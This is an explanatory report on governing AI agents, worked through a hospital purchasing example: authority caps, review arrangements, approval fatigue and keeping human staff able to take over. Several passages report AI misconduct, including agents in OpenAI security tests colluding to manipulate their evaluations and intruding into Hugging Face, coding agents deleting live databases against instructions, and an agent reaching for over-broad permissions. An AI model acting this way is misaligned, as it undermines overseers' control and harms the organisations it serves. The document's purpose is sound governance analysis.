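Experiments with teams of agents show that dividing work can weaken safety when no agent takes responsibility for the result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. It could not meet both goals, so the researchers could see which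 one the agents sacrificed. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager divided it among eight programmers, all using the same model.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other Claude models, and 5 points or less with the two least affected models. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they noticed it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap. The programmers had kept to their own parts, as instructed.

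Srinivasan and colleagues found that none of the review arrangements they tried reliably closed the gap. They tested separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another and review by the manager, and they also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. These results count against a simple version of separation of powers, in which an organisation adds a reviewing agent and expects it to catch what the others miss.

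The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any file. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, this combination brought most models close to the single agent's result but only partly helped one of them. The gaps in that task were smaller, from 3 to 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained them less clearly. The study used only Claude models, so it cannot show whether a reviewer from another developer would do better.

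This remedy is in some tension with Madison's advice because it gives one agent authority over everybody's work. A hospital that wants the benefit without another powerful agent could give the role to a person, or to an agent that can stop an order but not place one. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test either option.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied a different kind of division, in which each person has an agent and all the agents draw on a scarce resource. They compared these teams with a single agent that served everybody. Their experiment therefore shows the drawbacks that splitting work can have, but provides little evidence about whether one agent can check another.

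In one test, agents working for up to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30%, and teams whose agents could not communicate achieved 7%. The share of agents that ever acted fell as teams grew, from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16 with Claude Sonnet 5.

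In another test, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, and an agent had to move a routine appointment to fit each one in. When the relevant facts arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded with 70% of patients and the coordinator with 85%. In 80% of the teams' failures, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the test, but the clinic still had not booked the patient.

Better instructions more than closed this gap. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call, the Opus 5 teams succeeded 95% of the time across all the clinic tests, compared with 84% for a coordinator without those instructions. Agents can therefore divide work successfully, but someone has to foresee where they will fail. The remedy also depended on the task. A lead agent improved the use of the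 computing budget but hardly helped with shared food orders, where agents often checked out before reading one another's messages.

### If the branches share goals or errors

Checks between AI agents fail if every agent has the same flaw. Suppose three copies of a model rank, approve and audit contracts in turn, and each lets through 10% of the bad ones. If their errors were independent, only 0.1% of bad contracts would pass all three. But suppose 4% of bad contracts contain something that fools every copy, and the remaining errors are independent. Then about 4% would pass all three, forty times as many, and adding more copies would not bring the figure below 4%.

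An AI auditor can also miss errors that it shares with the system it audits. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked an answer correct whenever both had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when it had made a mistake itself.

Shared goals could be worse than shared errors, because agents with a common goal might look for ways round their separation. Törnberg reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately in OpenAI's security tests exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. About 700 took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn more about the tests. An organisation therefore cannot assume that agents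 will stay separate just because it started them separately. These agents had the same kind of task and a common interest in passing it, so agents with opposing tasks might not cooperate. Whether models would also protect one another from replacement is a question about patient strategic systems.

One reply to this objection is that people can hold one of the branches. Their errors overlap less with the models' errors, and they don't share whatever goals training may have given the models. But a person helps only with the contracts she examines. If the director checks a random tenth of those that passed the three agents, and catches every bad one among them, the share of bad contracts getting through falls only from 4% to 3.6%.

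The human branch also needs information that doesn't come through the agents. AgentCity's judges read a record that the enforcement software produces, and American legislators under term limits often had to rely on the agencies they were supposed to supervise. In a hospital, an auditor can call five wards a week and ask the nurses whether the gloves arrived and whether they tear, without relying on the ranking agents.

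Suppliers that lose a bid could have the personal motive that AI auditors lack, because they gain if they can prove the ranking was unfair. They also know the market. Public procurement law in many countries already lets losing bidders challenge an award. A hospital group could have its agents record the reasons for each ranking and let people outside the purchasing department hear complaints. That would be much closer to Madison's kind of check than using a second copy of the same model as an auditor. It would work less well for suppliers that had stopped bidding.

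The balance of power can also shift through more than purchasing. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues point out that people now use one institution to correct another. Governments regulate companies, for example, while voters and the press put pressure on governments. The paper argues that when people lose influence in one area, they tend to lose it in others. Companies run largely by AI could spend their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. All these institutions might keep their formal powers while AI systems increasingly determined how they used them.

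Something similar could happen within the hospital group. The purchasing agents save money, so the finance office starts using them to prepare its budgets. Those budgets leave less for human auditors, so the audit office buys agents of its own to cope. After a few years the three departments still formally check one another, but the same model does much of the work in each. Each purchase looks reasonable by itself, so to prevent this the group would have to track which models all its departments use.

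### What the extra checks cost

Using two providers means paying two sets of fees, training staff on two systems and doing some work twice. Disagreements between them also take up the director's time. If the group makes 5,000 purchases a year and the agents disagree on a tenth of them, somebody has to settle 500 disputes. If nobody has time, staff may make it a rule to follow one developer's ranking, and the second provider then adds little beyond the option of switching to it.

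Communication between agents also takes a lot of computation. Teams of Opus 5 agents that could message one another processed about 3.4 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) in a single run of all 74 scenarios in Paliskara and colleagues' published benchmark. Much of that computation is wasted if the agents don't act on what they read.

Separation also slows decisions and can make them worse. A hospital that required a proposal, a vote and an appeal period for every saline order could run out of saline. In shared food orders, Paliskara and colleagues got better results by blocking checkout until an agent had read all its messages, but such a rule makes everyone wait. In economic theory, dividing oversight can reduce efficiency even when it works. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) found that having two regulators instead of one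 left a firm with less profit from its private information but led to a less efficient outcome.

Using more agents and providers also gives attackers more targets. Both developers may hold the hospital's supplier files, so a thief needs to break into only one of them. If either developer's agents can place an order alone, an attacker has two ways to steal money. If both must approve each order, the attacker has to deceive both, but can stop all purchasing by disabling one. A group might therefore require both to approve a five-year equipment lease, which can wait a day, and let one agent reorder gloves by itself.

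## How can an AI system's authority be capped, and do caps hold?

A hospital group is using authority caps if it lets one agent reorder gloves but requires two approvals for a five-year lease. Caps are probably the easiest safeguard to introduce, because the agents keep working and nobody has to learn a second system. Caps can limit several things, and each kind of cap leaves a gap.

| What the cap limits | Example from the hospital group | What it still allows |
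|---|---|---|
| Amount | No order above €5,000 | Many small orders that add up to a large one |
| Scope | Gloves, saline and dressings, but no scanners | Choosing the same glove supplier every time |
| Duration | Permission to order flu vaccine ends on 31 January | A ten-year contract signed on 30 January |
| Reversibility | Only orders that the hospital can cancel free of charge | Many cancellable orders with a lasting joint effect |
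| Delegation | A logistics sub-agent may book deliveries but may not pass the task on | Creating many sub-agents |
| Total share of decisions | The agents' rankings may settle at most 80% of purchases | Settling the 80% that matter most |

*Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider, than on drafts and other reversible work. Such a rule would affect few actions. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. But its model classified those actions one at a time, and a series of reversible actions can have a permanent effect. For example, a local supplier could close permanently after losing all of the hospital's glove orders, even if the hospital could have cancelled each order it placed elsewhere.

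### Permissions that can only shrink

Software can enforce a cap only if someone has written it precisely. A precise permission specifies a resource, an operation, constraints and a time-to-live, which is how long the permission lasts. For example, a permission might let an agent place orders from a catalogue of gloves and saline for thirty days, using only approved suppliers and spending at most €5,000 per order. The ordering system refuses anything the permission doesn't explicitly allow.

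Agents often pass work to other agents, so the permission has to cover that too. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that every step in a chain of delegation must reduce the authority passed on. An agent may then do only what all the unexpired permissions above it have in common. If those permissions are *P*₁ to *P*ₙ, its authority is

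*A* = *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ

Suppose the director may buy anything up to €50,000 for the next year. She allows a purchasing agent to buy consumables up to €5,000 for thirty days. That agent tells a sub-agent it may buy saline up to €10,000 for sixty days. The sub-agent can buy saline only up to €5,000 and for thirty days.

Without this rule, an agent could get around its limit by asking a more powerful agent to act for it. Security engineers call the misused helper a confused deputy. The time limit has to shrink as well, or a sub-agent could keep ordering after the original permission expired, much as the infusion pumps arrived after the technicians had shut down the purchasing agents.

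Besides allowing or refusing an action, Tallam's design can pause, narrow, modify, postpone or reverse it, or pass it to a person. For example, an order for €5,400 of saline could go ahead at €5,000, with a buyer deciding on the rest. In tests of the core software, the narrowing rule held on every trial and each decision took less than ten microseconds. Tallam has not yet tested the whole system with working agents, but caps are clearly burdensome for reasons other than computing time.

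The limit also has to be outside the model. Wang and colleagues describe how a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database although its user had told it to change nothing. They point out that an agent weighs a prohibition in its prompt against its other instructions, so it is not a real barrier. The hospital's ordering system can reject an order for €5,001 whatever the agent has concluded. A sandbox goes further by isolating an agent from everything outside a defined area. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability.

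### Limits that move with the evidence

A fixed limit on an AI agent's authority may become too high or too low as conditions change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes limits that rise and fall with the evidence that an agent is reliable under current conditions. People set a ceiling, and within it software keeps checking whether the tests that justified the agent's authority are still valid and still apply.

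Shajari's example is a trading agent that has passed its tests in calm markets. If markets become turbulent, those tests are no longer good evidence of how it will perform. The software might then lower the agent's trading limit, require human approval or restrict it to making recommendations, even though the agent hasn't changed. New evidence can restore its authority, but only up to the ceiling.

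Similarly, if a fire closed the hospital's main glove factory, the agents' limit could fall from €5,000 to €500 until buyers had compared a week of rankings with their own judgement. A new version of the agents' model could trigger the same review, since Shajari does not assume that an agent keeps its authority after such a change.

Orders already waiting when an agent's limit is lowered need separate treatment. Shajari gives each state of an agent's authority a version number. If an agent gets approval for a €4,000 order under version 41, and its limit falls before the order goes out, the ordering system rejects the order because version 42 now applies. Shajari tested the design only for trading, with a simulated broker, so it is unclear how well it would work elsewhere.

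One drawback is that the agents do less when the human buyers are busiest. Another is that a year of low prices may justify repeated increases in the agents' authority, which is how the hospital's agents gained influence in the first place. Only the ceiling stops that growth, so the rules for raising it matter more than the rules for adjusting their authority below it.

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) suggest widening what an agent may do only if there is evidence that its authority has firm bounds, that someone would detect a failure and that the organisation could recover safely. They offer this as a rule of thumb, not a tested standard. A record of savings on hospital purchasing would not meet it alone, because it doesn't show how quickly the hospital would notice a bad contract.

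### Legal ceilings on agency

A hospital can always raise a cap it has set on an AI system's authority, but a legal cap would be harder to change. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* divides agency into three properties that regulators might measure: how rigidly a system keeps to its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles.

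To take the measurement, researchers would train probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate a property from the model's internal activity. For example, if *h* is that activity and *v* is the direction in it that corresponds to persistence, changing *h* to *h* + α*v* should make the model more or less persistent. A controller would adjust α until the probe showed the permitted level. Regulators could then require tests before release, set lower limits for sensitive uses and impose a hard ceiling on all agents. Insurers could charge more for agents with greater agency.

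Earlier researchers used this method to read and change a chatbot's impression of its user's age and education. The paper reports no test of whether the method works for agency. The method would also require access to the model's internal activity, which a hospital that rents a model normally doesn't have.

Even a perfect measure of agency would not measure influence. A ranking tool that never acts alone and stops at the first obstacle would score low, yet the director might still sign with whichever supplier it put first. The paper's comparison with emission standards also suggests that capping each AI system would not limit their total influence if the number of systems keeps growing, just as a limit on each car does not limit total pollution if the number of cars keeps growing.

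### Small limits can add up

Suppose each of the group's 400 wards and departments has its own purchasing agent, which may spend up to €5,000 a day. Together the agents can spend €2 million a day without any of them exceeding its limit. If the group normally spends €300,000 a day, an error that all 400 copies share could raise spending to more than six times the normal level.

A shared budget of €400,000 controls the group's total spending better than a lower limit for each agent. Each agent keeps its €5,000 limit but must reserve money from the shared budget before it sends an order. The software has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step, or two agents could both see the last €5,000 and both spend it. To keep the total to €400,000 with individual limits alone, the group would have to cap each agent at €1,000, and a ward that needed a €3,000 pump would have to wait even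 when total spending was low.

A spending cap has to cover delegated orders too. An agent with a €5,000 limit could create ten sub-agents with €4,000 each. Each sub-agent would have a narrower permission than the agent that created it, as Tallam requires, but together they could spend €40,000. An agent should therefore have to divide its own limit among its sub-agents.

Actions that are harmless separately can also do harm together. An agent might split an €18,000 purchase into four orders of €4,500. In Tallam's example, an agent may read confidential material and may send messages outside the company, but not both in the same session. The hospital's system could add up all orders to one supplier over a month, and stop an agent that has read rival bids from writing to suppliers.

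A shared budget causes delays on busy days. If the wards need €460,000 of supplies, the last €60,000 has to wait for a buyer. At €1,500 an order, that is 40 orders, which take four hours at six minutes each. Wards that order late in the day would wait longest, so the group would need a reserve for urgent cases. The shared budget also depends on a running total, and if that fails, ordering either stops or continues without a limit.

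A cap on total spending still doesn't limit influence, because the agents could stay within budget every day and choose every supplier. A cap on their share of decisions would address this. Suppose the group makes 5,000 purchases a year that require choosing a supplier, and the agents may settle at most 80% of them. Human buyers would then have to make at least 1,000 choices without seeing the agents' ranking. At two hours each, 1,000 choices would take 2,000 hours a year, more than one full-time job.

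The group should choose by lottery which purchases go to the buyers. If staff chose, they might keep the easy glove orders for themselves and leave the scanners to the agents. In return for the expense, the group would learn from the buyers' choices what it might have bought without the agents.

### Approving without checking

Caps on formal authority send decisions to a person, which helps only if the person examines them. Suppose the director has time to check 500 of the 5,000 purchases properly, and the agents are well informed about 95% of purchases. Under one cap, the agents place 4,000 orders themselves and send her 1,000. She checks 500 and signs the other 500 as recommended. The agents' ranking has then determined 4,275 purchases, which is 95% of the 4,500 she did not check.

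Now the group tightens the cap so that 2,500 purchases reach her. She still has time to check only 500, so she signs the other 2,000 as recommended. The tighter cap has changed only who signs, since the agents still settle 4,275 purchases. It could even reduce her control. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands showed that people check less carefully as requests pile up.

Frequent approval requests also lead people to turn the checks off. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, experienced Claude Code users let it act without approving each action far more often than new users did, though part of that difference may reflect users changing a cautious default setting.

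But other figures that Anthropic published in August 2026 support the same conclusion. By June, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

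In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence. They propose that an AI system causes either danger or needless friction when its authority doesn't match the organisation's ability to supervise it. This is a hypothesis from interviews, but the Claude Code figures suggest that friction can also create danger, when people turn off checks that annoy them.

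Experienced users still supervise Claude Code, since they interrupt it more often than beginners do. However, most of the common reasons for interrupting were about getting the work done. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions classified by Claude, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People may also supervise complex tasks least, even though supervision matters most there. On Anthropic's API, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% of actions on complex ones.

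Interrupting an agent works only if there is time to do it. Wang and colleagues report that a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of a firm called PocketOS in about nine seconds. The hospital could hold routine orders until four in the afternoon, giving a buyer time to look through the day's list and cancel any mistakes. Supplies would sometimes arrive a day later, and urgent orders would need an exemption.

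The hospital could send the director only as many of the larger purchases as she can check. It might set the cap so that the 450 largest reach her and have software pick another 50 at random from the rest. At an hour each, these checks would take 500 hours a year, roughly a third of her working time. If the largest 450 account for 70% of spending, she would control most of the money. The agents would place the other 4,500 orders by themselves, so the cap would look looser than before, but she would have checked every order she approved.

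*Intelligent AI Delegation* applies the idea of span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively, to AI agents. It argues that organisations need to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. It also notes that for high-stakes work, thorough monitoring might make using AI more expensive than hiring a person.

The director might do even better by approving plans instead of orders. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that they examine a few large decisions more closely than many small ones. But people may reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, so this doesn't show that they would notice a harmful plan.

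Software can also do some of the checking. Anthropic's automated reviewer ignores users' broadest approval rules, such as one that allows everything run through Python, and returns control to the user after it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and the reviewer caught Claude trying to use a role with full control over the account. Such a check suits actions that are dangerous by themselves, but it would have no reason to block an ordinary action repeated many times, such as the thousandth order from the same glove supplier.

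### Permissions that outgrow their purpose

A permission that was sensible when granted can be far too broad a year later. Wang and colleagues found 44 incidents in which authority had spread beyond its purpose, 28 involving agents with high autonomy and 16 involving systems with low autonomy. They describe permissions that nobody renews, narrows or withdraws, and that therefore remain available after circumstances have changed. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, could still return stored material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had deleted them or made them private.

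Some permissions are too broad from the start. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a digital key meant for managing web domains, but the key also allowed destructive changes to live systems. Amazon's Kiro, which took a cloud service offline, had inherited an engineer's access and place in the approval process. A hospital can avoid this by giving each agent its own identity and permissions written for its task, instead of letting it use a buyer's account. Tallam's rule helps only if people choose sensible limits, since a buyer could give an agent every permission they hold except a trivial one and still comply.

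Short expiry dates remove permissions that people forget to revoke, but someone has to handle the renewals. If a hospital has 400 agents with six permissions each, and every permission lasts 90 days, it faces almost 10,000 renewals a year. At five minutes each, they take about 800 hours, and staff who process that many will probably stop reading them.

The group could instead write permissions for a dozen roles, such as ordering ward supplies, so that renewing one of a role's six permissions renews it for every agent in that role. That leaves about 290 renewals a year, which take less than 100 hours even at twenty minutes each. But a permission written for a whole role will be wider than some of its agents need.

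People also widen permissions on purpose. The director raised the agents' limit from €5,000 to €50,000, and she was entitled to do so. The group could require the finance office to agree to any increase, and could make the increase expire after three months unless purchasing produced the kind of evidence that Zhu and Cai ask for.

Caps can deny agents authority they would have used well. Anthropic believes its models can already handle more autonomy than users give them. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic sells the product, and the figures don't show that fewer interventions caused the better results. But they suggest that a cap can become needlessly tight within months as models improve.

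Models might also try to widen their own permissions. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published in September 2026, bars the company's in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that a model unable to finish a job within the rules should let the job fail. Under that rule, a purchasing agent that reached its €5,000 limit would have to leave an order unplaced rather than split it or use a buyer's password.

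When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it in training, and a model may not always follow rules it has learned. The ordering system would therefore still need its own limit. The code also restricts only the model. If the director raises the limit to €50,000 because she is tired of small orders, an agent that follows the code perfectly can spend up to that amount.

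## Can people stay able to take over from AI?

A spending cap sends large orders to human buyers, and an emergency shutdown sends them every order. Neither works if the buyers can no longer do the job. Rotation has the same weakness, because the hospital group can dismiss its agents on the due date only if the wards will still get supplies even if the new agents aren't ready. Another developer's agents could fill in, but models from different developers make some of the same errors and sometimes depend on the same cloud company, so the group may still need people.

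### Why automation leaves people the hardest work

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how this problem arises in automated factories and cockpits. Designers who think human operators are unreliable try to remove them by automating what they can, and leave the rest to the operators. The remaining work usually includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine is harder than doing the job manually was before automation. Skills fade without use, so experienced operators who have spent years watching a machine may now perform like inexperienced ones. They also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. Yet they take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge adds that the first operators of an automated plant can draw on what they learned by running it manually, but later operators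 will not have that experience.

Watching the machine is also difficult. Even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Making them log the readings doesn't help much, since people can write down a number without noticing what it is. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

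Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice from everyday faults. In the hospital group, the agents handle the routine glove orders and the buyers handle the shortages and disputed contracts. But buyers used to learn from the routine orders which suppliers keep their promises.

### Doctors working with and without AI

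Bainbridge's argument doesn't establish how fast skills fade. The most discussed evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting such growths in late 2021. The centres used the software on some dates and not on others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

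The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience. They did nearly half of their examinations in the later period without AI, so regular unaided work did not prevent the fall.

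AI may not have caused it. The study was observational, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several published criticisms. The patients differed between the two periods, although the result held after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which is odd if the doctors had lost skill.

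A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no difference between these doctors' rates before and after AI.

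The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it. The data are also compatible with a real loss, from 28.3% to about 23%.

Both studies could be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. The Polish situation resembles a sudden outage, when people who used AI the day before have to work without it, while the Norwegian one is closer to a planned removal, after which people have months to recover. A hospital group that copes with scheduled rotation might therefore still struggle with an outage.

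A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the result, notes that the study took place at a single centre and that the researchers included developers of the software. A letter to the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors in the study found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI. The letter suggests that the software may direct doctors' attention to trivial growths. If so, a test of unaided skill should measure how often doctors find what matters most, as well as how often they find anything.

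### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with various aids switched off. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did for them. Only one of the 16 completed the navigation tasks without a significant error.

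When the researchers made an altimeter give false readings, every pilot said something was wrong, but only 11 checked another instrument, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. The study was small and did not compare these pilots with others who had flown without automation, so it can't show how well they could once do these tasks.

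Manual skill can fade as well. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly chosen airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. A purchasing director whose buyers have twenty years' experience should therefore still ask when they last placed an order by themselves.

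### People who never learned the work

New buyers may never have worked without agents. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Half could use a chatbot that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 17% lower on the quiz and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need to supervise AI. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more.

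The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
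| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

People who asked the AI for explanations learned far more than people who had it do everything, and took only a few minutes longer. This pattern is plausible, but the groups were tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have asked more questions.

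Experiments in other fields also suggest that the kind of help matters. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of such research, describes a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in which access to a GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48%. Once they lost access, these students did 17% worse in the exam than students who had never had the tutor. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that a tutor that gave more structured support largely avoided this harm.

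AI can also improve learning. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning not cheating* that people who practised writing with an AI tool improved more than people who practised alone, and with less effort. The AI tool group did no better than people who only saw an AI-written cover letter, so the benefit probably came from studying a good example. A new buyer might learn from an agent's ranking in the same way, as long as she has to explain it or try to improve on it.

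Most of this research follows individuals for minutes to weeks. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that effects across whole workforces are hard to see because records of AI use show people applying skills they already have, but not whether newcomers are acquiring them. A hospital group could fail to notice for years that new buyers weren't learning the job, since purchasing would run well until the last experienced buyer retired.

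### Skill, information, people and authority

Skilled buyers can't take over if they don't know what is happening. Bainbridge reports that operators of manual plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A buyer who takes over from the agents needs to know which orders are open, which deliveries are late and what the agents have promised to whom. If this information is only in the agents' notes, she may have to ring the suppliers one by one. The group could have ordinary software produce a nightly list of open orders, stock levels and supplier contacts, and store it where buyers can read it without the agents.

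There also have to be enough buyers. If *n* buyers can each place *q* orders a day, and the hospitals need *D* orders a day, the share that they can cover is

*nq*/*D*

Suppose that ten buyers used to place 20 orders a day each, for a total of 200. AI agents now place 2,000 a day, mostly small ones, because wards have stopped keeping large stocks. Even if all ten buyers still worked there at their old speed, they could place only a tenth of the orders. If four have retired and the other six take 50% longer per order, those six can place 80 a day, or 4%.

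Training can restore the buyers' old speed, but it can't make them ten times faster than that. The group therefore needs a plan for which services continue. Suppose 1,500 of the daily orders are routine restocking, and a simple program can repeat last week's quantities. The other 500 orders need a decision. Ten buyers in good practice could handle 200 of them a day, so 300 would be unplaced after the first day and 1,500 by the end of a working week. The buyers would order drugs and surgical supplies first and leave furniture and equipment leases for later.

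Stock determines how long the group can keep this up. Two weeks of critical supplies, at an assumed €100,000 a day, would tie up €1.4 million. At 5% interest, that costs €70,000 a year, not counting storage and waste. The agents may well have saved money by running down this stock.

Finally, someone needs the authority to act. If an agent starts placing absurd orders at two in the morning, the buyer on duty must be allowed to stop it without first finding the director. She also needs her own account in the ordering system, a spending limit high enough for emergencies, and suppliers that accept orders from a person.

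Formal permission to take over from an AI isn't enough if a person no longer trusts their own judgement. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), based on interviews and discussions with staff who used an AI planning tool, quotes a physicist who reported always checking the AI and added, "I sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree".

### Ways of keeping people in practice

The simplest way to keep a skill is to use it. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, warns that continuous use of automation does not maintain pilots' manual flying skills. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice.

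Practising without AI gives worse results wherever AI would have improved them. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, doing one examination in ten without AI would mean that about eight more patients in every thousand had adenomas that went undetected. Real-world results vary. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in US veterans' hospitals found a benefit for doctors of every skill level, whereas the experienced Norwegian doctors had none.

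The main drawback of purchasing without agents is that it takes more time and money. Under a cap on the agents' share of decisions, buyers would work 2,000 hours a year, which would give each of ten buyers about five weeks of practice. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that alternating between days with and without AI is enough. Two weeks without agents might work better, but none of these studies compared different schedules.

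Drills test the whole fallback at once. On an unannounced day, the group switches off the agents and has the buyers run purchasing from the stored list. This would show whether the passwords still work and how many orders people can place. It would also measure the buyers' skill instead of leaving the group to guess it. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study of 30 airline pilots who believed they had kept a high degree of skill, yet flew every test manoeuvre below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate.

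Drills may reveal more about people's skills than they teach. In Casner and colleagues' study, seven of the 16 pilots said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings at least sometimes in their airline's regular training, but they handled the simulated failures no better than the others. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge argues that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies. The group could vary its drills by withholding the stored list in one and, in another, leaving the agents on but planting an error in their rankings.

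How often to hold drills depends on the skill. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment in which trained pilots stopped flying for four months. The pilots kept most of their skill with the controls, but became significantly worse at recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations. Purchasing relies mostly on mental skills like these, so an annual drill is probably too rare. A two-day drill every two months would take ten buyers a total of 120 working days a year, more than half of one person's working year, not counting any harm from late orders.

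Rotating staff through manual work spreads the practice more evenly. *Flying the Needles* recommends moving pilots between long-haul and short-haul flights more often, or having them fly both. The hospital group could keep two buyers on a manual desk at all times and rotate all ten through it, so each spends about ten weeks a year there. That costs two salaries, less the value of the orders the desk handles. Unlike an occasional drill, the desk also gives new buyers somewhere to learn.

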